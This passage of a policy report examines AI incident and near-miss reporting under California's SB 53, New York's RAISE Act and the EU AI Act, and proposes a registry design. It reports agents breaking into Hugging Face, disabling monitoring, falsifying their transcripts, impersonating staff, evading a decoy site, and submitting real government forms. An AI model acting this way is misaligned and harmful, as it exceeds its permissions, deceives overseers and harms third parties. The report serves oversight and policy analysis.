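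These conclusions about blocked attempts are readings of the texts. Snow's statement concerned only the Hugging Face break-in.

### Other ways a regulator could learn of near misses

A second reporting channel in SB 53 may capture some near misses. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If OpenAI had assessed the notes its agents were leaving for each other in May, a summary could have reached the state before July.

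However, developers must summarise only the assessments they make, so a developer that makes none has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can reward companies for skipping assessments or making them less rigorous, unless the law also sets minimum requirements. They also criticise some state laws for limiting how these summaries are shared, since the federal government may be best placed to act on them.

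A developer's own promises could also make it legally responsible for reporting near misses. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that promised in its framework to report every escape from a test environment could therefore face a penalty for breaking the promise. But the law doesn't require such a promise, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

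Outsiders have already tried to hold OpenAI to its framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to. Outsiders can check a written commitment to publish, but they can't check whether a company has reported an incident they have never heard of.

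The EU Code of Practice explicitly mentions near misses. When a signatory reports a serious incident, it should include a root cause analysis and any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. This is more than California requires, and it resembles the follow-up reports that Canadian laboratories send. But signatories report the near-miss data only after a serious incident, when it is too late to serve as a warning.

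### What do regulators publish?

California keeps individual reports confidential and exempts them from its public records law, the kind of law campaigners used to expose Texas A&M. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

Developers and members of the public can both submit reports through Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which doesn't show how many the office has received. From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must not name companies or include anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

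New York has no incident reports to count yet, but when Hochul announced the RAISE Act, she promised annual reports from the new office. The European Commission has published a form for reporting serious incidents with general-purpose models, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes, but it does not appear to have published any figures. The AI Act does not require authorities to publish incident reports, and it requires them to protect confidential business information.

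So far, nobody outside these offices can tell how many reports developers have filed, if any. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The definition is so narrow that if developers have filed no reports, they could be complying fully or ignoring the law.

The summaries could contain little information even once they are published. If California reviewed two incidents in a year, it could hardly describe either in detail without identifying the company, because there are so few frontier developers. Canada can publish useful statistics partly because it has about a thousand licences and a broad reporting definition that produces dozens of reports a year.

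### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026. It wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). These incidents would be "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

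The word "could" might extend OpenAI's definition to an agent that tries to enter another company's systems and fails. But the definition would not cover the payroll login, since no third party is involved, or an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring, or an attack that destroys another company's data without revealing it. The proposal closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but would probably miss many incidents unlike it.

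Arnold and Llerena would have developers report any information likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and safeguard failures. They would keep these reports short, allow more time for less urgent events and let companies combine or anonymise some of them. They also want agencies to have the power to refine the definition of what must be reported and to investigate.

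This would capture far more near misses, but "likely to change understanding" is a vague test for a company facing a fine. An agency would have to define it with specific examples. Otherwise one developer might report every odd transcript while another reported almost nothing, and nobody could compare their reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that California must also make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents and decide how to sort that information.

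The federal government has no comprehensive AI law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

All three proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would set up evaluations of AI models, which could reveal failures that a company had not reported. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That could give the government evidence from tests, but it would come too late if a model escaped during training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, who could see a near miss without waiting for the company to decide whether it met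 a definition.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would give them a stronger reason to prevent break-ins, but also a reason to keep quiet about any that the victim hadn't noticed. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Any bill already introduced will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

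A federal reporting rule might also affect the states. New York's new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office could therefore replace the current definition with a federal one, whether stronger or weaker, without another vote by the state legislature.

### Protection for employees who report

When a company decides that an event isn't reportable, an employee may be the only person who can tell the government about it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic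 risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

The whistleblower protection covers employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). An engineer on a billing team who sees an AI agent attacking another company may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

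The threshold is also a problem for near misses. A safety researcher who saw the agents' notes in May and thought her managers were ignoring them would probably have had no unreported incident to complain about, because the notes had injured nobody. To be sure of protection, she would have had to reasonably believe that a few messages in a software store pointed to a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's general employment law might have protected her, but only if she thought OpenAI had broken some other law.

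SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover employees who give information to journalists. This limits what can reach a public incident list, since AI incident databases depend heavily on news reports.

New York's final act omits whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general whistleblower law still applies. In the EU, the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act. This protection helps when a rule has been broken, but if developers don't have to report near misses, keeping quiet about one may not break any rule.

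Unlike aviation's reporting system, which protects people who report their own mistakes, these laws protect employees who expose their companies. An engineer who connected a test to the real internet by mistake needs to know that she won't lose her job for admitting it, and none of these laws guarantees that.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and its testing practices. Boone reported that Bonta wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A company can therefore face a major lawsuit over an incident it had no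 duty to report under the state's AI law.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and its new framework for recognising misaligned behaviour. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

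According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public page listed 19 cases in mid-October. The two figures may not be comparable, since one published case could cover several escapes and some of the 19 may not have been losses of control. But the public had no way of knowing about the larger number until the state investigated.

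Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, even a prosecutor with subpoena power had trouble getting the kind of record that a Canadian laboratory files routinely.

After the suit, other developers' lawyers might reasonably advise them to publish less. Bonta uses several of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its report that agents had disabled monitoring. He also cites OpenAI's figure of 80 to suggest that the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg". Arnold and Llerena had predicted in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI was already under scrutiny by then, and 15 states later joined in demanding answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney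 General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

On the other hand, much of the complaint is about secrecy and misleading promises, which fuller and earlier disclosure might have avoided. The break-in is also a poor test of how much voluntary disclosure harms a company. Hugging Face had already announced it and would probably have traced it to OpenAI eventually, so OpenAI could not realistically have avoided a lawsuit by staying silent. The other incidents are a better test, because people outside the company might never have discovered some of them.

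SB 53's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million, which is small for a large developer. It is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion. The EU's maximum for the larger company would be $600 million. Neither system gives much protection to a company that reports an incident. A report on the Commission's form is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't guarantee a lower fine. SB 53 doesn't promise leniency for reporting either, and it lets the attorney general, who enforces it, pass incident reports to other agencies.

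Developers usually have no duty to report a near miss and little chance of being caught if they don't, so the prospect of a lawsuit may decide whether they report one. It may also affect how hard they look for near misses. OpenAI could give the attorney general a figure of more than 80 because it had kept its agents' logs and searched them. A developer that had deleted its logs could truthfully have answered that it didn't know.

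## Which laboratory reporting gaps would an AI registry inherit, and what design could close them?

An AI registry, a record of AI incidents kept by someone other than the developers, could fail in the same five ways as laboratory records: nobody notices an event, somebody notices but doesn't report it, a regulator receives the report but doesn't publish it, the published total has no denominator, or nobody investigates the cause.

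Logs should make AI incidents easier to notice and count than laboratory accidents. However, developers own the logs and have to worry about rivals, investors and plaintiffs when deciding what to share.

### Events that nobody notices

A developer can search its agents' logs for incidents it missed months earlier. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The police criticised the delay, but a laboratory whose technician didn't notice a splash in July would probably have had little evidence left to find by September.

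Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that instead. It did this once in May and 19 times in August, as Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department processed none of the applications, so this was a near miss.

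Searches like these depend on records that the developer could have deleted. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately document less if they fear their records will end up in court. A law that required reports but not logs could therefore leave regulators knowing less than before. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends specifying what data frontier developers must preserve. Dixon and Frase suggested in 2024 that AI systems should have something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which could save details of the system's surroundings and a technical snapshot of the model during an incident.

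OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack, so an agent's account of its actions isn't enough. The computer that runs the agent's commands should keep a separate log of them that the agent can't edit. According to Hoefer, the US government's voluntary guidance on incidents in AI training and testing, published in October 2026, calls for tamper-resistant logs.

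Developers also need to know how much their monitoring tools miss. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US standards agency NIST wrote with two security agencies, advises developers to validate their monitors. An auditor could do this by planting 100 staged near misses in the logs. If the monitor flagged 80 of them and had also found 40 real near misses, the real total would probably be about 50. This estimate assumes that staged cases are as hard to spot as real ones, which is doubtful for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. Even so, the test is easier to run than any test a laboratory could make of its staff's attention.

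Sometimes the developer doesn't have all the evidence. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. With an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, the developer may have no logs at all. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto in which such models powered a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, and the worm adapted its strategy as it spread. A registry for a few frontier developers would be easier to run than one for thousands of laboratories, but it would miss an accident with a program like this.

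A registry should therefore accept reports from victims, customers and outside testers as well. American aviation does this for collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions with commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7 percent of the reports and add details to another 7 percent.

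A bird strike leaves physical evidence, but the victim of an AI agent may see only some odd web traffic. Hugging Face detected intruders but didn't know whose agents they were. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source. Without them, a victim can report an attack but can't warn the company responsible.

### Events that developers keep to themselves

AI engineers, like laboratory technicians, may stay silent because they fear blame or think an event is trivial. But their company usually decides whether anyone outside hears about the event, and its motives differ from a university's.

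Competition discourages companies from disclosing near misses because a rival that had the same near miss and said nothing can present itself as safer. Lawsuits also discourage disclosure, because a candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. California has already used OpenAI's own disclosures against it in court.

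A stock market listing could make a company more or less likely to report incidents. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Listed companies in the United States must disclose certain security breaches, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements, so hiding a serious incident becomes riskier. But a near miss seldom costs enough to matter to investors, and executives who watch the share price have another reason not to report one voluntarily. Rules about security breaches are also poorly suited to cases where a company's own agent is the attacker. NIST distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target.

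Companies sometimes publish near misses. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to get into the database and impersonated named staff members. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one twice.

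The agents did no harm and no law required a report, but both organisations published accounts on the same day. Trajectory's account even mentioned a lapse in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks each was open because it knew the other would publish. If he is right, near misses that involve two organisations will become public much more often than those inside one company. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's break-ins, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

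A purely voluntary registry might also attract very few members. American railways copied aviation's confidential reporting system, with NASA running both. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined the railway version, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim see similar obstacles in AI, where developers are reluctant to share technical details with competitors and there are almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programs.

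#### Does disclosure punish the candid?

Reporting puts careful companies at a disadvantage if their reports become the main evidence against them, while rivals that looked less carefully have nothing to report. This is the best argument for giving reporters some legal protection. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process in which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

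Several proposals would protect AI companies when they report. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which are limited exemptions from liability. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests either liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators for firms that disclose near misses. Shrishak, in a 2023 article that Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, proposed limited immunity from fines and a receipt for each report. A company could show the receipt to regulators if a serious incident followed.

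The protection should cover the report, not the event. A victim could still sue using the logs and her own evidence, but not the developer's report to the registry. A developer would lose the protection if it reported late, left out facts it knew or deleted logs. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* similarly combines safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that independent auditors could help detect it.

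*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that the AI Act take an approach similar to the EU's aviation Regulation 376/2014, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of those who report and the removal of identifying details. This would give more protection to an engineer who admitted a mistake than to her employer, whose identity would be hard to hide.

American policy on protecting companies that report AI incidents is unclear. According to Aydogan, the White House's AI task force declared in October 2026 that companies must disclose and remedy incidents, but it named no penalties. A month later, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reported that the task force had urged federal agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they report critical incidents. However, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs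 Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes a discussion about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. A developer would be unwise to report an incident on the basis of Emergent's account. Even if that account is accurate, guidance to federal agencies would not stop a state attorney general from suing.

#### Will trivial reports swamp the system?

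Wei and Heim warn against reporting thresholds so low that a system fills up with reports of little use, which could happen to an AI registry if it counted every blocked action. Vague thresholds cause problems too. When American rules were unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects were safety problems, and one later recalled cars for the same defects.

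The small number of frontier developers makes this problem manageable. If ten developers each reported 100 near misses a year, with repeated cases of one fault grouped, the registry would receive 1,000 reports, fewer than the 1,484 select agent identifications that US laboratories reported in 2024. Developers could send serious reports immediately and the rest in quarterly batches. There would be far more reports if every business that uses AI had to file them, so a registry should probably begin with developers and a few high-risk users.

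A registry could start from NIST's definition of a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside is affected. NIST defines a control near miss as an event that "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident. If an agent escapes from a test and harms nobody, that is an incident under NIST's definition, though it would be a near miss if incidents were defined by harm. These definitions would cover many events that the state laws leave out.

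NIST's definition still has a gap because it excludes actions that result from an attacker's instructions. If a malicious web page tricked an agent into trying a stolen password, a registry would need another category for the event. NIST also advises developers to set criteria and severity scores for both incidents and near misses, but leaves the scores for future work.

### Reports that the public never sees

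Laboratory regulators mostly publish totals and keep individual reports secret. AI regulators have two further reasons for secrecy. A published account of a flaw may help attackers, and removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity.

Software companies usually handle the first problem by delaying publication until they have fixed the flaw. This works less well for AI because, as Wei and Heim note, developers may not be able to fix a model's behaviour as easily as they patch a security hole. If a registry waited for a complete fix, it might never publish. Stein-Perlman and colleagues add that details of some incidents could help others develop dangerous abilities, which no patch would prevent. A registry should therefore set a date for reviewing each piece of information it withholds and require someone to justify withholding it any longer.

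*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that each covers many cases. This protects privacy but leaves out practical detail, as in Canada's laboratory statistics. There are only a few AI developers, so categories broad enough to hide a company's identity would be nearly useless. It would be better to name the company and protect the privacy of its staff and customers.

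At a minimum, a regulator can publish how many reports it has received, even if there are none. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges national systems partly on this, by checking whether official records of specific incidents have appeared since 2024. It also checks whether reporting explicitly covers near misses. California's office has published no count, so it would not yet meet even the minimum.

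#### A sample record

*FLARE-AI* (2026) reviewed several existing reporting forms, including a MITRE form for attacks on AI systems, a form from Mozilla's 0DIN for people who find security flaws and want a reward, and the AI Incident Database's form for events in the news. None of these three is a natural place to report an agent that misbehaved when no attacker was involved and the news didn't cover it.

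The invented record below describes the case of the agent that finds a payroll password. It has three versions because a regulator checking the report needs the most detail, a developer looking for the same fault needs less, and the public needs the least.

| Field | Regulator sees | Other developers see | Public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Complete logs, customers' names and the exact instructions | During office tasks, the agent found passwords in shared folders and tried them elsewhere; sample instructions for testing | An office agent tried to enter payroll systems with passwords it had found |
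| Safeguard that held | In 2,994 runs, the systems refused all logins by agents; in six, the password had expired; evidence for each | The same totals | The same totals, with a note that the six were stopped only by luck |
| Plausible harm | Altered pay and stolen bank details for up to 4,000 staff at one named customer | Altered pay and stolen bank details | Altered pay and stolen bank details for up to 4,000 people |
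| Number of runs | 3,000 of 2 million, by week and model version; monitors checked every run | 3,000 of 2 million, all checked | 3,000 of 2 million, all checked |
| Cause | Probably training that rewarded finished tasks regardless of how the agent got access; training records and test results | The same explanation, with a summary of the tests | The same explanation in plain language |
| Fix | New training, with full results and a date for the next check | New training method; attempts fell to 40 in 1 million runs | New training; the rate fell from 0.15 to 0.004 percent |
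| What is withheld | Nothing | Customers' names and trade secrets | Also the sample instructions, until a review in six months |

If a form recorded only whether a safeguard had worked, all 3,000 runs would look the same, and readers could not pick out the six in which only luck protected people's pay.

The public version includes the number of runs, which a company might prefer to keep secret for commercial reasons. If a regulator accepted that argument, it should still publish the rate. The last row lets readers tell a deliberate omission from a question that nobody asked.

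Other developers are the hardest audience to serve. They can make the best use of the sample instructions, but they are also competitors, so sharing with them can raise antitrust questions. The Frontier Model Forum's members already have a sharing agreement, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. A neutral registry could pass on the middle column so that companies don't have to contact their rivals.

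### Counts without a denominator

The number of runs measures agent activity better than Canada's number of laboratory licences measures laboratory activity, but runs also vary. An agent that works for a week has more chances to misbehave than one that answers an email, so the registry should also collect the hours agents worked and the kinds of tasks they did.

The registry should also record how many agent runs each developer checked. Suppose two developers each had 1 million runs. One checked them all and found 40 near misses, while the other checked a random 5 percent and found 10. Without the number of runs checked, the second developer would look safer, even though its 10 cases suggest about 200 near misses in total.

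A sample with no near misses can also leave many undetected. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen runs and finds no near miss, she can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of finding none is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. Across 2 million runs, there could still be nearly 2,000 near misses.

*Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows the criminologists' term "dark figure" for cases that developers don't disclose, and argues that a reporting system needs to count contained cases as well as failures. Suppose a safeguard stops 990 attempts by one model and misses ten. After the model is updated, the safeguard stops 4,950 and misses 50. It still stops 99 percent of attempts, and failures have risen fivefold only because the new model makes five times as many. Without the contained cases, engineers might think the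 safeguard was broken and spend months repairing the wrong thing.

Even a well-constructed rate can mislead if people treat it as a score, because more reports may reflect better detection, as an article on Apolitical, a site for public servants, points out. Publishing the rate alongside the share of runs that were checked would help readers tell better detection from worse behaviour. Ranking developers would be a mistake until their monitoring is roughly comparable.

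Copies of a model share their faults, but retraining can repair every copy the developer controls, whereas a laboratory has to retrain its technicians one by one. Incident rates before and after a fix are therefore especially informative for AI. They are much less useful for open models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Reports that nobody investigates

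*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting reports does not in itself reduce risk. Somebody has to find the cause, and methods for this are still immature in AI. One approach is fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from an event through the combinations of failures that could have produced it. The paper cites a 2024 demonstration by Mylius in which language models suggested possible causes from incident reports. This could help when there are many reports to analyse, but a language model can't recover a fact that the company left out.

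Investigations can also be too narrow. In July 2026 the High Court in London recorded that submissions on behalf of the Crown Prosecution Service had cited two legal authorities that did not exist, possibly because of generative AI. People noticed the error before the main extradition hearing, and it did not affect the outcome. The service reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer. Apolitical notes that this review could show whether the lawyer had repeated the mistake, but not whether colleagues were using the same flawed process.

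Investigators of an AI incident can rerun it to test what caused it, which laboratory investigators can't do with a tired technician. If they suspect that an instruction to "never give up" caused a break-in, they can put the same model in a sealed copy of the situation 1,000 times with the instruction and 1,000 times without it. But the developer has to keep the old model and the test environment and let the investigators use them. OpenAI did not let METR's team query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

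The results may implicate the company as much as the model. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that describing agents as "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the break-in possible. Recording "rogue agent" as the cause would be like blaming a laboratory accident on a careless technician without mentioning the missing face shield.

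#### Will companies' lawyers write the reports?

Legal duties may encourage the shortest report that complies, as the carmakers' evasions suggest. But mandatory reporting has also produced information and changed behaviour elsewhere. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit about 90 percent of the reports in a central US database of medical product problems. They also cite a finding that identity theft complaints fell by about 10 percent on average after states required companies to report data breaches to attorneys general.

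A registry would do better to rely less on the prose in reports. A developer could send a short notice within days and add the cause and the fix later. Wei and Heim think such staged reports may suit serious incidents. Fixed fields, such as the number of runs checked, are harder to fill in vaguely than a paragraph. The regulator also needs the power to ask follow-up questions, because the first report may be insufficient. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

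The most serious cases need investigators who don't work for the developer. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, is the usual model. It has no power to regulate, and it lets companies and outside experts take part in its investigations, which gives them access to information and a reason to cooperate. US law also keeps the board's reports out of civil suits for damages. With the same protection, an AI equivalent could publish a frank account of a company's mistakes that plaintiffs couldn't use in a suit for damages.

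Such a board could not investigate 1,000 near misses a year, but it might choose ten, including some minor ones picked at random so that developers could not predict which reports would lead to a visit. Access may be improving, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, according to Singh. OpenAI has also backed the FRONTIER Act's provision for mandatory independent verification. But the companies could withdraw their promise, and testing a model before release is a different job from investigating after something has gone wrong.

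### How the main proposals compare

Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposed in 2024 that the United States combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, because each kind can make up for weaknesses in the others. Voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents, and mandatory reporting misses those that lawmakers didn't foresee. Members of the public may notice new kinds of harm because they use AI in conditions that developers never tested. A common set of categories would make the reports comparable, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents.

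Little of this existed at the time, and CSET (2025) still found no such national framework in a follow-up paper. Three states have since passed reporting laws, and California accepts reports from the public as well as developers. The October guidance from NIST and its partners added voluntary federal channels that cover near misses. But there is still no broad federal duty to disclose, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. The investigation agency also remains a proposal.

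Wei and Heim drew their design choices from nine American industries but did not recommend one complete system. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability. A company won't confide in an agency that may fine it, so they suggest that pursuing both could require separate systems. Mandatory reports usually go to regulators, while agencies that can't punish companies are more likely to win their trust. Regulators may also have a reason not to invite reports if a long list of incidents would make them look bad.

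More reporting systems also mean more paperwork. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. AI companies could easily face similar duplication, with three states, the EU and several federal bodies all asking for reports on the same event. A single form that every authority accepted would spare companies from writing a separate report for each and would let researchers combine the data.

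Tsipursky's proposal for Australia, in *AI near misses*, is narrower and more public. The country's new AI Safety Institute would keep a public register of near misses, starting with government agencies and high-impact systems. His examples include a benefits system that wrongly flags hundreds of applications before staff intervene. To keep out trivial errors, the register would cover only events that reveal a recurring fault, threaten an important right or service, affect many people or expose a weakness that could cause serious harm. Each public entry would explain how the problem was detected, what prevented greater harm, what changed and whether the failure recurred. Regulators could receive fuller confidential reports.

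| | Dixon and Frase | Wei and Heim | Tsipursky | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | An independent outside body, under one national framework | Regulators for mandatory reports, often a non-regulator for voluntary ones | The AI Safety Institute, with fuller reports to regulators | Builds on the existing state and EU systems |
| Protection | Lighter obligations for voluntary reports | No punishment for reporting one's own near misses; clear rules on liability | Credit for prompt reports, tougher treatment of concealment | Trials of safe harbours |
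| Publication | Standard data that researchers can compare | Depends on severity and on who could learn from it | A public summary of each near miss | Lessons shared across the industry |
| Independent investigation | A new agency for significant incidents | Describes the transport safety board as a model | None proposed | Required for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses |

The public would learn the most from Tsipursky's register, but it would depend on organisations to explain their own failures correctly. His threshold also relies on words such as "significant" and "substantial", which a company reluctant to report could interpret in its own favour. Dixon and Frase, along with GovAI, propose a better approach to investigation. Wei and Heim explain most clearly why the body that receives self-reports should not also issue fines.

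These proposals are mostly compatible. A regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious near misses, a body without the power to fine could collect protected voluntary reports, and both could send summaries to a public register. An independent board could investigate a selection from either source. The main difficulty would be stopping the regulator from using the confidential reports as leads, since companies would stop submitting them once one led to a fine.

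Australia may provide an early test. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached the Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government's proposed national standards could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*). Even a modest version of these standards should give companies a named official to call at any hour, before they have finished their own investigation.
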